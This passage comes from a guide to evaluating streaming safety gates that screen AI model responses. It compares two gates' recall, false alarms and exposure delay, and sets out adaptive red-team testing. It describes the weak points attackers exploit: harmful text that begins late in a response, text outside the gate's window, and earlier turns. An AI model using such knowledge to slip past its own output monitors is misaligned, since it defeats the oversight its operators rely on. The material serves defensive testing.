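| False alarms on the 100 safe continuations | At most 5 | 13 | 2 |
| False alarms on the 400 other safe responses | At most 20 | 2 | 13 |
| Delay after a late onset | At most 20 tokens | 70 tokens | 10 tokens |
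| Average exposure, late onset | At most 15 tokens | 65 tokens | 10 tokens |
| False alarms in 10,000 ordinary responses | At most 4 | 3 | 4 |

Gate A misses 42 of the late-onset responses, each of which exposes all 100 harmful tokens. It stops another 46 after the onset, and each of those exposes 70 + 20 − 40 = 50 tokens. The 12 it stops early expose none. The total is 4,200 + 2,300 = 6,500 tokens, or an average of 65 per response. Gate B misses ten responses, and the buffer holds back all the harmful text in the rest.

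Only Gate B is fit for use. Gate A is better at catching responses that are harmful from the start, and this offsets, in its F1 score, its misses on responses that turn harmful later. Most harmful responses are harmful from the start, but an attacker can choose the kind that turns harmful later. Gate B's result is uncertain, since 90 catches out of 100 is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

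### Testing by people who know the defence

The first four checks use text that nobody wrote to defeat the gate. Many evaluations add a static attack set, a fixed list of known attacks, often collected against other defences. This is useful for checking that an update hasn't made the gate vulnerable to an old attack again. It can't show what happens when an attacker sees where a response stopped and tries something else, or how long it takes to find an attack that exploits this gate's weaknesses. If developers trained the gate on similar attacks, it may detect those and little else. Even a high block rate offers little reassurance, because an attacker can keep reusing one attack that works.

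In adaptive testing, testers can change their approach in response to what the gate does. They should know what the gate reads, how often it checks, how much text the service holds back and how far back its memory goes. They can then concentrate on what it misses, such as text outside its window, earlier turns, or meaning that is clear only from the request. Testers can do much of this work with a planted secret instead of dangerous material. If the secret is a door code, it would need more than four digits so that testers can't guess it. A secret tests the buffer, the memory and the stopping rule, but the operator still needs specialists to test whether the gate detects harm in a field such as chemistry.

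For each successful attack, the testers should record how many hours and attempts it took, whether the same method works on other questions, and how good the answer was. Lenin and colleagues run weekly attacks on a system that has both a request guard and a response guard, and attribute each success to the guard that should have stopped it, so the developers know which one to repair.

A test campaign that finds no successful attack is hard to interpret unless the report gives its length. If testers would break a gate once every 100 hours on average, at a constant rate, a 50-hour campaign would find nothing 61% of the time. Testers would need about 300 hours without a success to be 95% confident that the true average is longer than 100 hours. Even Anthropic's much larger campaigns produced too few high-risk attacks to rank its newer systems.

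When testers get through the gate, retraining it on their attack may block only that attack. The same testers should therefore attack the retrained gate, starting with variants of what worked. The original attack then goes into the static set, and the first four checks must be rerun, because retraining may also have changed when the gate stops harmless responses.
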